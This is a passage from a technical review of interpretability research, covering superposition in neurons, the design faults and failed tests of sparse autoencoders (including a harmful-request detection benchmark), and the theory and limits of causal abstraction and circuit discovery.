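The companion study measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the test measured how many of the strongest neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The number needed rose in all four families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons into experts.

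| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These results show that a complete account of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is easy to describe, but they don't show that any neuron serves more than one function.

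The study also qualified the original figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because each model sends similar tokens to the same expert. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used, but it plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

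### Compression between the layers

Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She thinks well-trained models at or near full capacity compress features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons.

One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the stream has 768 dimensions, and the 36,864 neurons in the 12 MLP layers all write to it.

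Another reason is interference, which Linsefors had studied in toy models. Suppose that 50 features are active in the stream at equal strength, in random directions. Reading off one of them also picks up noise about √(50/768), or 0.26, times as strong as a feature. A neuron can filter out that much noise by firing only above a threshold. If the neurons were in superposition as well, they would add more noise, and she thinks that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved.

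She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. VPD found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers. If superposition were common there, one would expect more components than neurons, although a method that missed rare components would also give a low count.

If she is right, the sparse autoencoders that Cunningham and colleagues trained, mainly on the residual stream, would still have something to untangle, but those that Bricken and colleagues trained on MLP neurons might not.

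### Whether researchers were right to leave neurons

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition is possible by demonstrating it in a network whose features they knew, and the 2026 evidence doesn't change that. The new evidence is about whether superposition occurs in real networks. It counts fairly strongly against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, and more tentatively against it in the MLP neurons of language models.

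Superposition in the residual stream is a separate question from superposition in neurons, and direct evidence for it is recent. Superposition should leave "interference weights", connections between unrelated features that are useless or harmful to the model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to study these weights. They wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that their group at Anthropic had previously lacked a trained transformer in which they could point to specific examples.

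Superposition was one reason researchers moved from studying neurons to studying dictionary features, but they also had practical reasons. Their tools explained few neurons in 2023, and in Anthropic's blind test the median dictionary feature scored far higher than the median neuron. The move was therefore reasonable at the time, even if the theory was wrong about neurons.

Neurons can also be poor units of analysis without any superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of arrangement as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* offers a possible real case in AlexNet,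 an older image network, where principal components gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons. There are never more principal components than neurons, so their advantage doesn't depend on extra features. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva propose a compromise that builds features from groups of neurons.

Retraining could help decide between superposition and recursive generalization. If unrelated things share a neuron only because they don't interfere, many groupings are about equally good, so a model trained from a different random start should group things differently. If neurons grow by recursive generalization, related things should often end up together again. Researchers could train several copies of a language model with different numbers of MLP neurons, sample neurons at random, and include weak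 activations as well as strong ones. People who didn't know which responses came from the same neuron could then judge how closely the responses were related.

Stable groupings alone wouldn't be enough, because superposition might also produce them when features are correlated. Researchers would also need to repeat the check that the car circuit failed. They would look for later neurons that read a feature from a combination of neurons, none of which represents that feature on its own. They would then disrupt the combination to see whether the model loses the feature. Finding many such circuits in a random sample would restore superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. If researchers found almost none, even in models with very few neurons, they would lose the main reason they gave in 2022 for untangling neurons before studying them.

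## The redesign of sparse autoencoders and the tests that went against them

Few interpretability researchers questioned superposition in neurons before 2026. But within months of the debut of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool built to deal with superposition, they began finding faults in it. Two of these faults, shrinkage and absorption, follow directly from how researchers trained the first SAEs, and both led to new designs. Deeper theorems about what an SAE can recover had much less effect on what people built. From 2025, some poor test results made people doubt the whole approach.

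### Shrinkage

The first SAEs minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features, known as the L1 penalty. Suppose there is only one feature, its true strength is 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. The SAE looks for the strength *a* that minimises

(1 − *a*)² + 0.2*a*.

The derivative is −2(1 − *a*) + 0.2, which is zero at *a* = 0.9. The loss there is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, while the correct answer, *a* = 1, has a loss of 0.2. The SAE therefore gets a lower loss by underestimating the feature. It subtracts 0.1 whatever the true strength, so a feature at 0.3 becomes 0.2, and a feature at 0.1 or below becomes 0.

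Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked through this calculation and looked for the effect in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In the first five of the six layers they tested, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. Retraining only the decoder, without the penalty, recovered 24% of the performance that the language model lost when it ran on reconstructions. The calculation implies that a feature's frequency shouldn't matter, but the size of the correction was strongly correlated with frequency (0.79).

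Statisticians already knew about this problem. The lasso, a regression method from 1996, uses the same penalty, and the first "s" in its name stands for "shrinkage". One known remedy is to use the lasso to choose the variables and then refit without the penalty, which is close to what Wright and Sharkey did.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) redesigned the SAE itself in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They pointed out that the encoder both determines which features are active and estimates how strong they are. The sparsity penalty helps with the first task but biases the strength estimates. Their Gated SAE separates the two tasks and applies the penalty only to the first. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. In a small blind study, people found its features about as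 interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

Three months later, in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which penalises the number of active features instead of their strength. The SAE learns a threshold for each feature. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. Strong features therefore keep their full strength, but the SAE still loses weak ones. With a penalty of 0.2 per active feature, a feature with a true strength of 1 now comes out at exactly 1, because a lower value would add error without reducing the penalty. A feature at 0.3 comes out at zero, because dropping it adds only 0.09 of squared error and removes the 0.2 penalty.

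The third design, TopK, has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took it from a 2013 paper and applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They chose it partly to avoid shrinkage, but also because it makes an SAE easier to tune and improves the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Later users have adopted TopK specifically to avoid shrinkage, as in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning models.

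The Gated SAE is a clear case of theory changing practice, although the theory is a single line of calculus. Its designers cited Wright and Sharkey and illustrated the problem with the same one-feature calculation. They might well have changed the design without the calculation, because anyone who compared the lengths of the activations and their reconstructions would have noticed that something was wrong.

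### Absorption

The second fault appears when one feature implies another. Every occurrence of "lion" is also a word that starts with L. Suppose that the language model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and adds them together when it reads "lion". An SAE can rebuild this activation exactly in two ways:

- It can use "starts with L" and "lion", each at strength 1. Two features are active, with a total strength of 2.
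- It can replace the "lion" direction with a blend of both directions. One feature is active, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

The second option has a lower penalty whether the SAE penalises total strength or the number of active features. It requires the SAE to turn off "starts with L" whenever "lion" appears, which the encoder can do by giving the "lion" direction a negative weight. The feature then seems to mean "starts with L" but has an unexplained exception for lions. Better optimisation won't remove the exception, because it improves the SAE's score.

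Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered and named this problem in *A is for Absorption*. They tested whether any feature in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, could identify a word's first letter. In one SAE, a feature for words starting with S worked well on most of them, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", for which the SAE had a separate feature.

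Chanin and colleagues then switched features off one at a time to see which ones the model relied on to name the first letter of "short". The "short" feature had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared if they first removed the part of the feature's direction that a linear probe associated with S. So the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter. They found this absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some that used TopK. It was worse in larger and sparser SAEs, and no SAE feature matched the accuracy of a linear probe.

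They also reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could appear only together with another, the SAE learned one latent that combined the two and another that fired only when the second feature appeared without the first. They proved that this lowers the loss. The theory came after the observation, according to a follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. The researchers first found absorption in the Gemma SAEs, suspected that co-occurring features caused it, and built toy models to check.

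Designers soon found a use for the toy model. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version of it to test a design named after Russian nesting dolls. Their main SAE has 65,536 features, but its first 2,048 must also rebuild the activations without the rest, as must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If the smallest group contains "starts with L" but not "lion", then turning "starts with L" off on "lion" makes that group's reconstruction worse, so training now penalizes the exception.

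With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nesting. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run.

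A measurement contributed most to the development of Matryoshka SAEs. Designers could see from theory what caused the fault in earlier SAEs and what to change, and theory also gave them a setting where they could test a solution with few resources. The nesting came from an earlier method for making compact representations of data.

### Recovery theorems that builders left alone

The theorem with the most direct implications for design is about the encoder. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-layer encoder can't always find the right features, even when the activation contains enough information to determine them.

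Their illustration has three features in a plane, with at most two active at once. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart and all strengths are positive. Every point in the plane then has exactly one correct explanation, which uses the two directions on either side of it (or just one, if the point lies on a direction). Feature 1 is active everywhere except in the wedge between the other two directions, so it is active over 240 degrees. But a ReLU unit in a one-layer encoder is active only on one side of a straight line, and a 240-degree wedge is too wide to fit there. The encoder will therefore be wrong about feature 1 at some points, whatever weights it learns.

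The general theorem assumes that at most *K* of *N* features are active, with *K* at least 2, and that the network compresses them into fewer than *N* dimensions in a way that still allows perfect recovery. It covers every combination of up to *K* features, so the gap could be small on the combinations that actually occur. To find out whether a better encoder helps in practice, O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 features on one layer of GPT-2 and scored 500 features from each by how well a language model's descriptions predicted their activity. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE and 0.83 for one whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. However, 22% of the features in the second SAE never activated, twice as many as in the first. O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

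Few designers acted on this result. Matryoshka SAEs came out the following March with a one-layer encoder, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* still used one in 2026. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) is one exception. Its SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks one feature at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next, though mainly to capture hierarchies of features. One likely reason for the lack of interest is the extra computation that a more powerful encoder needs. Another is the worry at Anthropic that such an encoder might find features the language model can't use. O'Neill and colleagues considered this too cautious, since a language model's activations are the product of many layers of computation.

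Other theorems deal with identifiability, in this case whether the activations allow only one dictionary:

- *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes, among other things, that each input contains few features and that their directions are almost perpendicular. The data then determine the smallest set of features that could have produced them, even if nobody knows how many there are.
- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is more pessimistic. It guarantees full and unique recovery only when features are so rare that an input almost never contains two. Otherwise, features can shrink or vanish.
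- *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that SAEs with activation thresholds can find the true features under fairly strong conditions. JumpReLU SAEs already had such thresholds.
- *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers two trained SAEs that both rebuild every activation to within a small error. If each also gives its active features the strengths that minimise the error, the two SAEs must have nearly the same features.

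Researchers can't easily tell whether a real language model meets these conditions, because nobody knows its true features. Where they can check, the results are discouraging. An SAE with an L1 penalty breaks the last theorem's condition on strengths because of shrinkage. The SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues compared left 28–30% of the variance unexplained, so their error was not small. None of the common designs came from these theorems, and most predate them, though the 2026 theorem is too recent to judge.

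### Different seeds and random networks

In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs learn different features when only the random seed changes. If the features were the language model's real units, we would expect every run to find roughly the same ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes a partial remedy, which is to add a small penalty on the weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70m, the penalty increased the share of features that three seeds had in common and about doubled the success rate of steering. The average interpretability score, the usual measure, hardly changed, so it did not reflect a real difference between the SAEs.

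Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features an SAE finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested the hope that SAEs would find a complete list of indivisible features. They moved features between SAEs of different sizes and showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions found by the first, which split many of them further. The "Einstein" feature, for instance, split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

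Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs reveal anything about what a language model has learned. Their test resembles the 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made versions with random weights, and trained TopK SAEs on both the trained and the random versions. They scored 100 features from each SAE in a similar way, using a language model's descriptions of the features.

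The scores were similar for trained and random models, so a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Scores were much lower in a control that fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. The features themselves did differ between trained and random models. Those in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model builds up more abstract concepts. The result therefore counts more against the scoring method than against SAEs.

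### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The most influential negative result came from people who had helped to design the new SAEs. In 2024, one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team was to scale SAEs to larger models. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported testing whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

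They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous text into capital letters. The researchers expected SAEs to do well on this test because a detector based on a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to fit accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that can use the whole activation.

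| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Almost perfect, including on new kinds of prompt |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted the training prompts, but clearly worse on new kinds |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Clearly worse on new kinds |

The last row suggests that the SAEs lose information relevant to harmful intent. Training them further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

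Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case an SAE could work as intended and still have no feature for it. The SAEs had also helped the researchers find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. That probably made the linear probe look better. Smith and colleagues said these results alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar problems with unlearning and steering. Smith's team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority while keeping SAEs as one tool among several.

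One of the studies they cited was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which shares two co-authors with the DeepMind report. It found that SAE probes didn't consistently beat simple baselines, even in difficult conditions meant to favour them. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. If so, much of the work on shrinkage improved a metric that mattered less than SAE designers had assumed.

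### Whether theory had given any warning

Shrinkage is the only one of these failures that existing theory clearly predicted. The mathematics of sparse recovery had given researchers a reason to use the L1 penalty, but it had also shown that the penalty would bias the results.

Researchers could have seen from existing theory that features might vary between seeds, but they could not have worked out by how much. From 2006 onward, mathematicians proved that sparse data can have only one dictionary, but the proofs assume that you know the exact number of features and how many can be active at once. Nobody knows either number for a language model, so the theorems did not guarantee that different seeds would produce the same features.

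The result for random networks is easy to explain in hindsight. If an activation is a sparse mixture *Dz* of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, a sparse mixture of new directions with the same strengths. A random layer can therefore pass on structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues used this argument to help explain their results, but nobody seems to have used it beforehand to question the interpretability scores.

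The theorems concern whether an SAE finds the true features, not whether those features are useful for a particular task, such as detecting harmful requests. O'Neill and colleagues had proved a few months earlier that the encoder must make some errors, but they hadn't shown that these errors would affect the detection of harmful intent.

### Atomic features and the case for larger SAEs

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) gave a more optimistic explanation of the unstable features. It assumes that a model builds every activation from a fixed set of *M* "atomic" features, with at most *K* active at once. If the model uses enough different combinations, these features are hard to replace, because any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

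Real SAEs are much smaller than *M* and only approximate the activations. The central theorem, called the recovery principle, shows that they can still find the most common atoms. Suppose that atom *i* appears in a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs. An SAE with *m* features recovers it if

*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*),

where *T*(*m*) is the combined frequency of all atoms after the *m* most common ones, and *C* is a constant. As the SAE grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and more atoms pass the test. The proof assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active features, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no atom always appears together with another. A separate theorem covers parent and child features.

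The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the theorem covers a number of atoms proportional to √*m*, where *m* is the number of features in the SAE. Setting the unknown constant to 1 gives about 23 atoms for an SAE with 512 features and 362 for one with 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues drew three predictions from the theory and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They used TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

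The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger SAEs. The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

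The third and most surprising prediction is that large SAEs should recover parent features as well as their children. In the SAE with 512 features, the feature for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, this fell to 24%, as expected from earlier work on absorption and splitting. With 131,072 features, it rose back to 95%. At every level of three test hierarchies (word beginnings, places and species), average recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes.

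The theory suggests why. Suppose an SAE has room for only two features for pets. It does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". The number of features allowed to be active at once also matters. Absorbing a parent feature into a child leaves room for another active feature, which is less useful when the limit is higher. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip for "a" disappeared.

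This conflicts with the advice of 2024 and 2025. Chanin and colleagues thought that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough to solve absorption, and Bussmann and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs often got worse as they grew. If the atomic theory is right, many of those SAEs were too small or too sparse, and designers may not need special structures such as nesting.

The matches show that SAEs keep finding similar directions, but they don't yet show that these directions are the model's own units. The directions could partly reflect regularities in the text, which random networks also preserve, so repeating the tests on randomised models would be useful. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual streams of language models, where most of the negative results came from. It would also be useful to run the DeepMind test on harmful requests with a larger, less sparse SAE,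 since stable features have limited practical value if a linear probe still does better.

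## Causal abstraction and the proofs of its limits

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of possible features but doesn't explain how the network computes its answer. To test such an explanation, researchers change activations mid-run and check whether the output changes as predicted. Two groups developed nearly the same experiment, one using a formal theory of causation and the other using very little theory. Since 2024, theorists have proved several limits on what these experiments can establish and how much computation they need.

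### When one causal model abstracts another

A causal model consists of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the values of its causes. Intervening on a variable means overriding its equation and setting its value directly. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defined when a model with few variables correctly summarizes a model with many.

Suppose two towns with 100 voters each hold a joint referendum, which passes if more than 100 people vote yes. A detailed model has the 200 ballots as variables, and a simple one has only the two towns' totals. Setting the first town's total to 60 in the simple model corresponds to fixing that town's ballots so that 60 are yes votes. The result is the same whichever 60 they are, so the simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one. If the mayor's ballot counted twice, two ways of fixing 60 yes votes could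 give different results, and the simple model would no longer be an abstraction of the detailed one.

In general, a map τ translates every state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. Every state of the simple model must be the translation of some detailed state, and every permitted intervention in the simple model must have the same effect as its counterpart in the detailed model. The abstraction is constructive if each simple variable has its own group of detailed variables, as each total has its own ballots. The groups can't overlap, but some detailed variables may belong to none of them. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extended the definition to summaries that are slightly wrong. This matters because trained networks rarely match a program exactly.

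### Adding three digits

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the definition to interpretability. The network is the detailed model, and the simple model is a short program the network may have learned. Networks suit the theory unusually well because researchers can observe and change every variable in them.

In their example, a network adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The researcher suspects that it works like a program that first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. To test whether a certain group of neurons holds *S*:

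1. Run the program on (1, 2, 3), the base input. It outputs 6.
2. Run it again, but force *S* to the value it would have on a source input, (4, 5, 6). That value is 9, so the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. If they hold *x* + *y*, the network should also output 12.

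Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. One match proves little, as the next table shows. Each digit of (4, 5, 6) is three more than the corresponding digit of (1, 2, 3), so neurons that held *y* + *z* would also give 12. With a source input of (4, 7, 9), the possibilities give different outputs.

| What the swapped neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
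|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 14 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 17 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The definition therefore requires a match for each of the million pairs of inputs here, and a similar set of matches for the neurons that hold *z*. If all the matches hold, the program is a constructive abstraction of the network. A probe can't establish this, because it may find information that has no effect on the output.

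The researchers' main test used a difficult set of sentence pairs, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A tree of small logical steps determines how the two sentences relate, so the researchers wrote programs that computed parts of the tree and looked for those parts in each network. A version of BERT that got 88% of the pairs right partly matched the programs, while an LSTM that got 46% right showed no such structure.

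Geiger and colleagues credit the swap to their own 2020 work, which predates this paper, and other groups were also replacing activations by then. The theory added a standard for deciding which swaps, taken together, justify the claim that a network implements a program.

### Variables spread across neurons

The 2021 method assigned each variable to whole neurons, but a network may spread a variable across several. In 2023 Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for a rotation of the activations that gives each variable its own coordinates.

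Suppose one neuron holds 0.8*S* − 0.6*z*, another holds 0.6*S* + 0.8*z*, and later layers recover *S* and *z* and add them. The neurons' activations are (0.6, 4.2) on the input (1, 2, 3) and (3.6, 10.2) on (4, 5, 6). If only the first neuron's activation on (1, 2, 3) is replaced with its activation on (4, 5, 6), the network outputs 6.6. If only the second neuron's is replaced, it outputs 14.4. But a rotation of about 37 degrees recovers the values of *S* and *z*, which are (3, 3) on the first input and (9, 6) on the second. Replacing the first coordinate then gives (9, 3), and rotating back gives activations of (5.4, 7.8), from which the network outputs 12.

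After the researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets, DAS searches for this rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it to make swaps produce the program's answer as often as possible. The final score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in a separate test set for which the network gives the program's answer.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had already turned the same test into a training method. It trains a network to respond to swaps as a chosen program would, so that the network acquires the program's structure. Both this method and DAS clearly came from the theory, and their developers also worked on it.

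### Circuits without a program

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, finds the indirect object in a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They started from the model rather than from a program, first looking for the attention heads that affected the answer and then working out what each one did. They judged the resulting circuit by whether it reproduced the model's behaviour, left out nothing relevant and contained nothing unnecessary.

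The basic operation in such studies is activation patching, which is the same swap as an interchange intervention. Patching studies usually test whether the output moves toward the right answer, whereas Geiger and colleagues test whether it becomes the exact answer that a program predicts. Patching had some theory behind it, since Jesse Vig and colleagues had adapted causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020. This statistical method traces how a cause has its effect, but there was no general account of what a successful patch proved.

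*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to describe activation patching, circuit analysis, steering, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in the language of causal abstraction. These methods were already in use, so here the theory explained existing practice. Practice also changed the theory. According to the paper's January 2023 version, researchers studying modern models use operations that go beyond the interventions covered by the older theory, so the group had to generalise the theory.

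Circuit researchers borrowed from the theory later, and they borrowed mostly vocabulary. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses causal abstraction to define what it means for a representation to summarise a circuit. The theorists, in turn, adopted the indirect-object task as a test case, and DAS relies on the linear representation hypothesis.

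### Any network and any program

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, which translates activations into coordinates for the program's variables, can be any one-to-one function. They proved that every program for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

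- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the program.
- The network solves the task.

In the digit example, the network might add *x* and *y* first, while a wrong program adds *y* and *z* first. Because each input has its own activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and write *x* into one coordinate and *y* + *z* into another. If a swap leaves the coordinates at *x* = 1 and *y* + *z* = 11, the map can translate them back into any activations that make the network output 12, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The wrong program therefore passes every test, even though the network never adds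 *y* and *z*.

The fifth condition, that the network solves the task, is necessary because an alignment map can't change what the network does when nobody intervenes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally, using a reversible neural network as the alignment map.

The first task was to decide whether two comparisons, *a* = *b* and *c* = *d*, are both true or both false. They compared a small trained network with a program that makes the two comparisons separately and then checks whether they agree. With rotations, as in the original DAS experiments, the score fell sharply at the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are hard to find there. With the more powerful map, the score was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent location of the comparisons depended on the map. The powerful map also scored over 80%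 on an untrained network. The score for a program that copies *a* stayed near 50% with every map, probably because even the powerful map was too small.

The second task was the indirect-object task, tested on Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The program's one intermediate variable recorded which of the two names the text repeats. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the powerful map matched the program perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. The score for a rotation roughly followed the model's ability at the task.

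In a further experiment, the map scored low on test sentences containing names it had not seen in training. It had apparently memorised facts about particular names, which a researcher could have caught by holding some names back from training. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow every map, they can confirm any program. Tiago Pimentel, a co-author, had raised the same problem for probes in 2020, and probing researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

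### Many correct answers in very small networks

Ambiguity can arise even without powerful maps. Méloux and colleagues studied XOR networks so small that no learned map was needed. Each network had only 18 connections, so a computer could check all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets of connections. The researchers found many working circuits, as well as two different programs that passed every swap.

Two programs can compute the same function using different intermediate variables. For XOR, one program could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then return true if only the first condition holds. Another could compute whether the first input is 1 without the second, and whether the second is 1 without the first, then return true if either condition holds. Someone who wanted to edit one of these variables in a network would need to know which program the network used.

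Redundancy multiplies the number of circuits. If each of ten identical neurons is enough to produce an output, any nonempty group of them works as a circuit, which makes 1,023 circuits. Ten of these contain only one neuron, so a preference for small circuits still leaves ten equally good answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination. It notes that Méloux and colleagues, who found explanations even in random networks, still had many incompatible circuits after they required circuits to be both faithful and minimal.

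These results are about tiny networks. A large network might be less ambiguous because it has to do more, but it also has more room for redundancy. When researchers remove an important component from a language model, other components sometimes compensate.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

If many circuits work, researchers would naturally want the smallest. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025; first posted in October 2024) works out how hard this search and many related ones are in multilayer perceptrons, the simple networks that also make up the MLP layers of a transformer. Many of these searches are NP-complete or harder. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

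| What the researcher wants | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Believed to be harder still |
| A limited set of neurons to patch that switches the output | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| A working circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential | Fast | Unknown |

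Limiting the network's depth doesn't make the problem tractable, and neither does accepting an approximate answer in any of the five senses Adolfi and colleagues considered. Counting the working circuits is also intractable.

The last row of the table describes a "quasi-minimal circuit". One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons in a fixed order until the output changes. The neurons present just before the change form a working circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron, instead of one for every subset of neurons. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

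Worst-case hardness means that no fast method is likely to succeed on every network. Some networks may still be easy to search, and trained networks may have structure that helps. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it. They also point out that researchers can handle the NP-complete searches with software for logical satisfiability problems, which often works well in practice even though those problems are just as hard in the worst case.

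The proofs also explain some of what circuit researchers had already seen. A well-known automated method from 2023 removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the output. Because it runs so fast, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This helps explain why its circuits often behave sensibly on the texts that researchers tested, but contain unnecessary parts and fail on other texts.

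### Ways to narrow the maps

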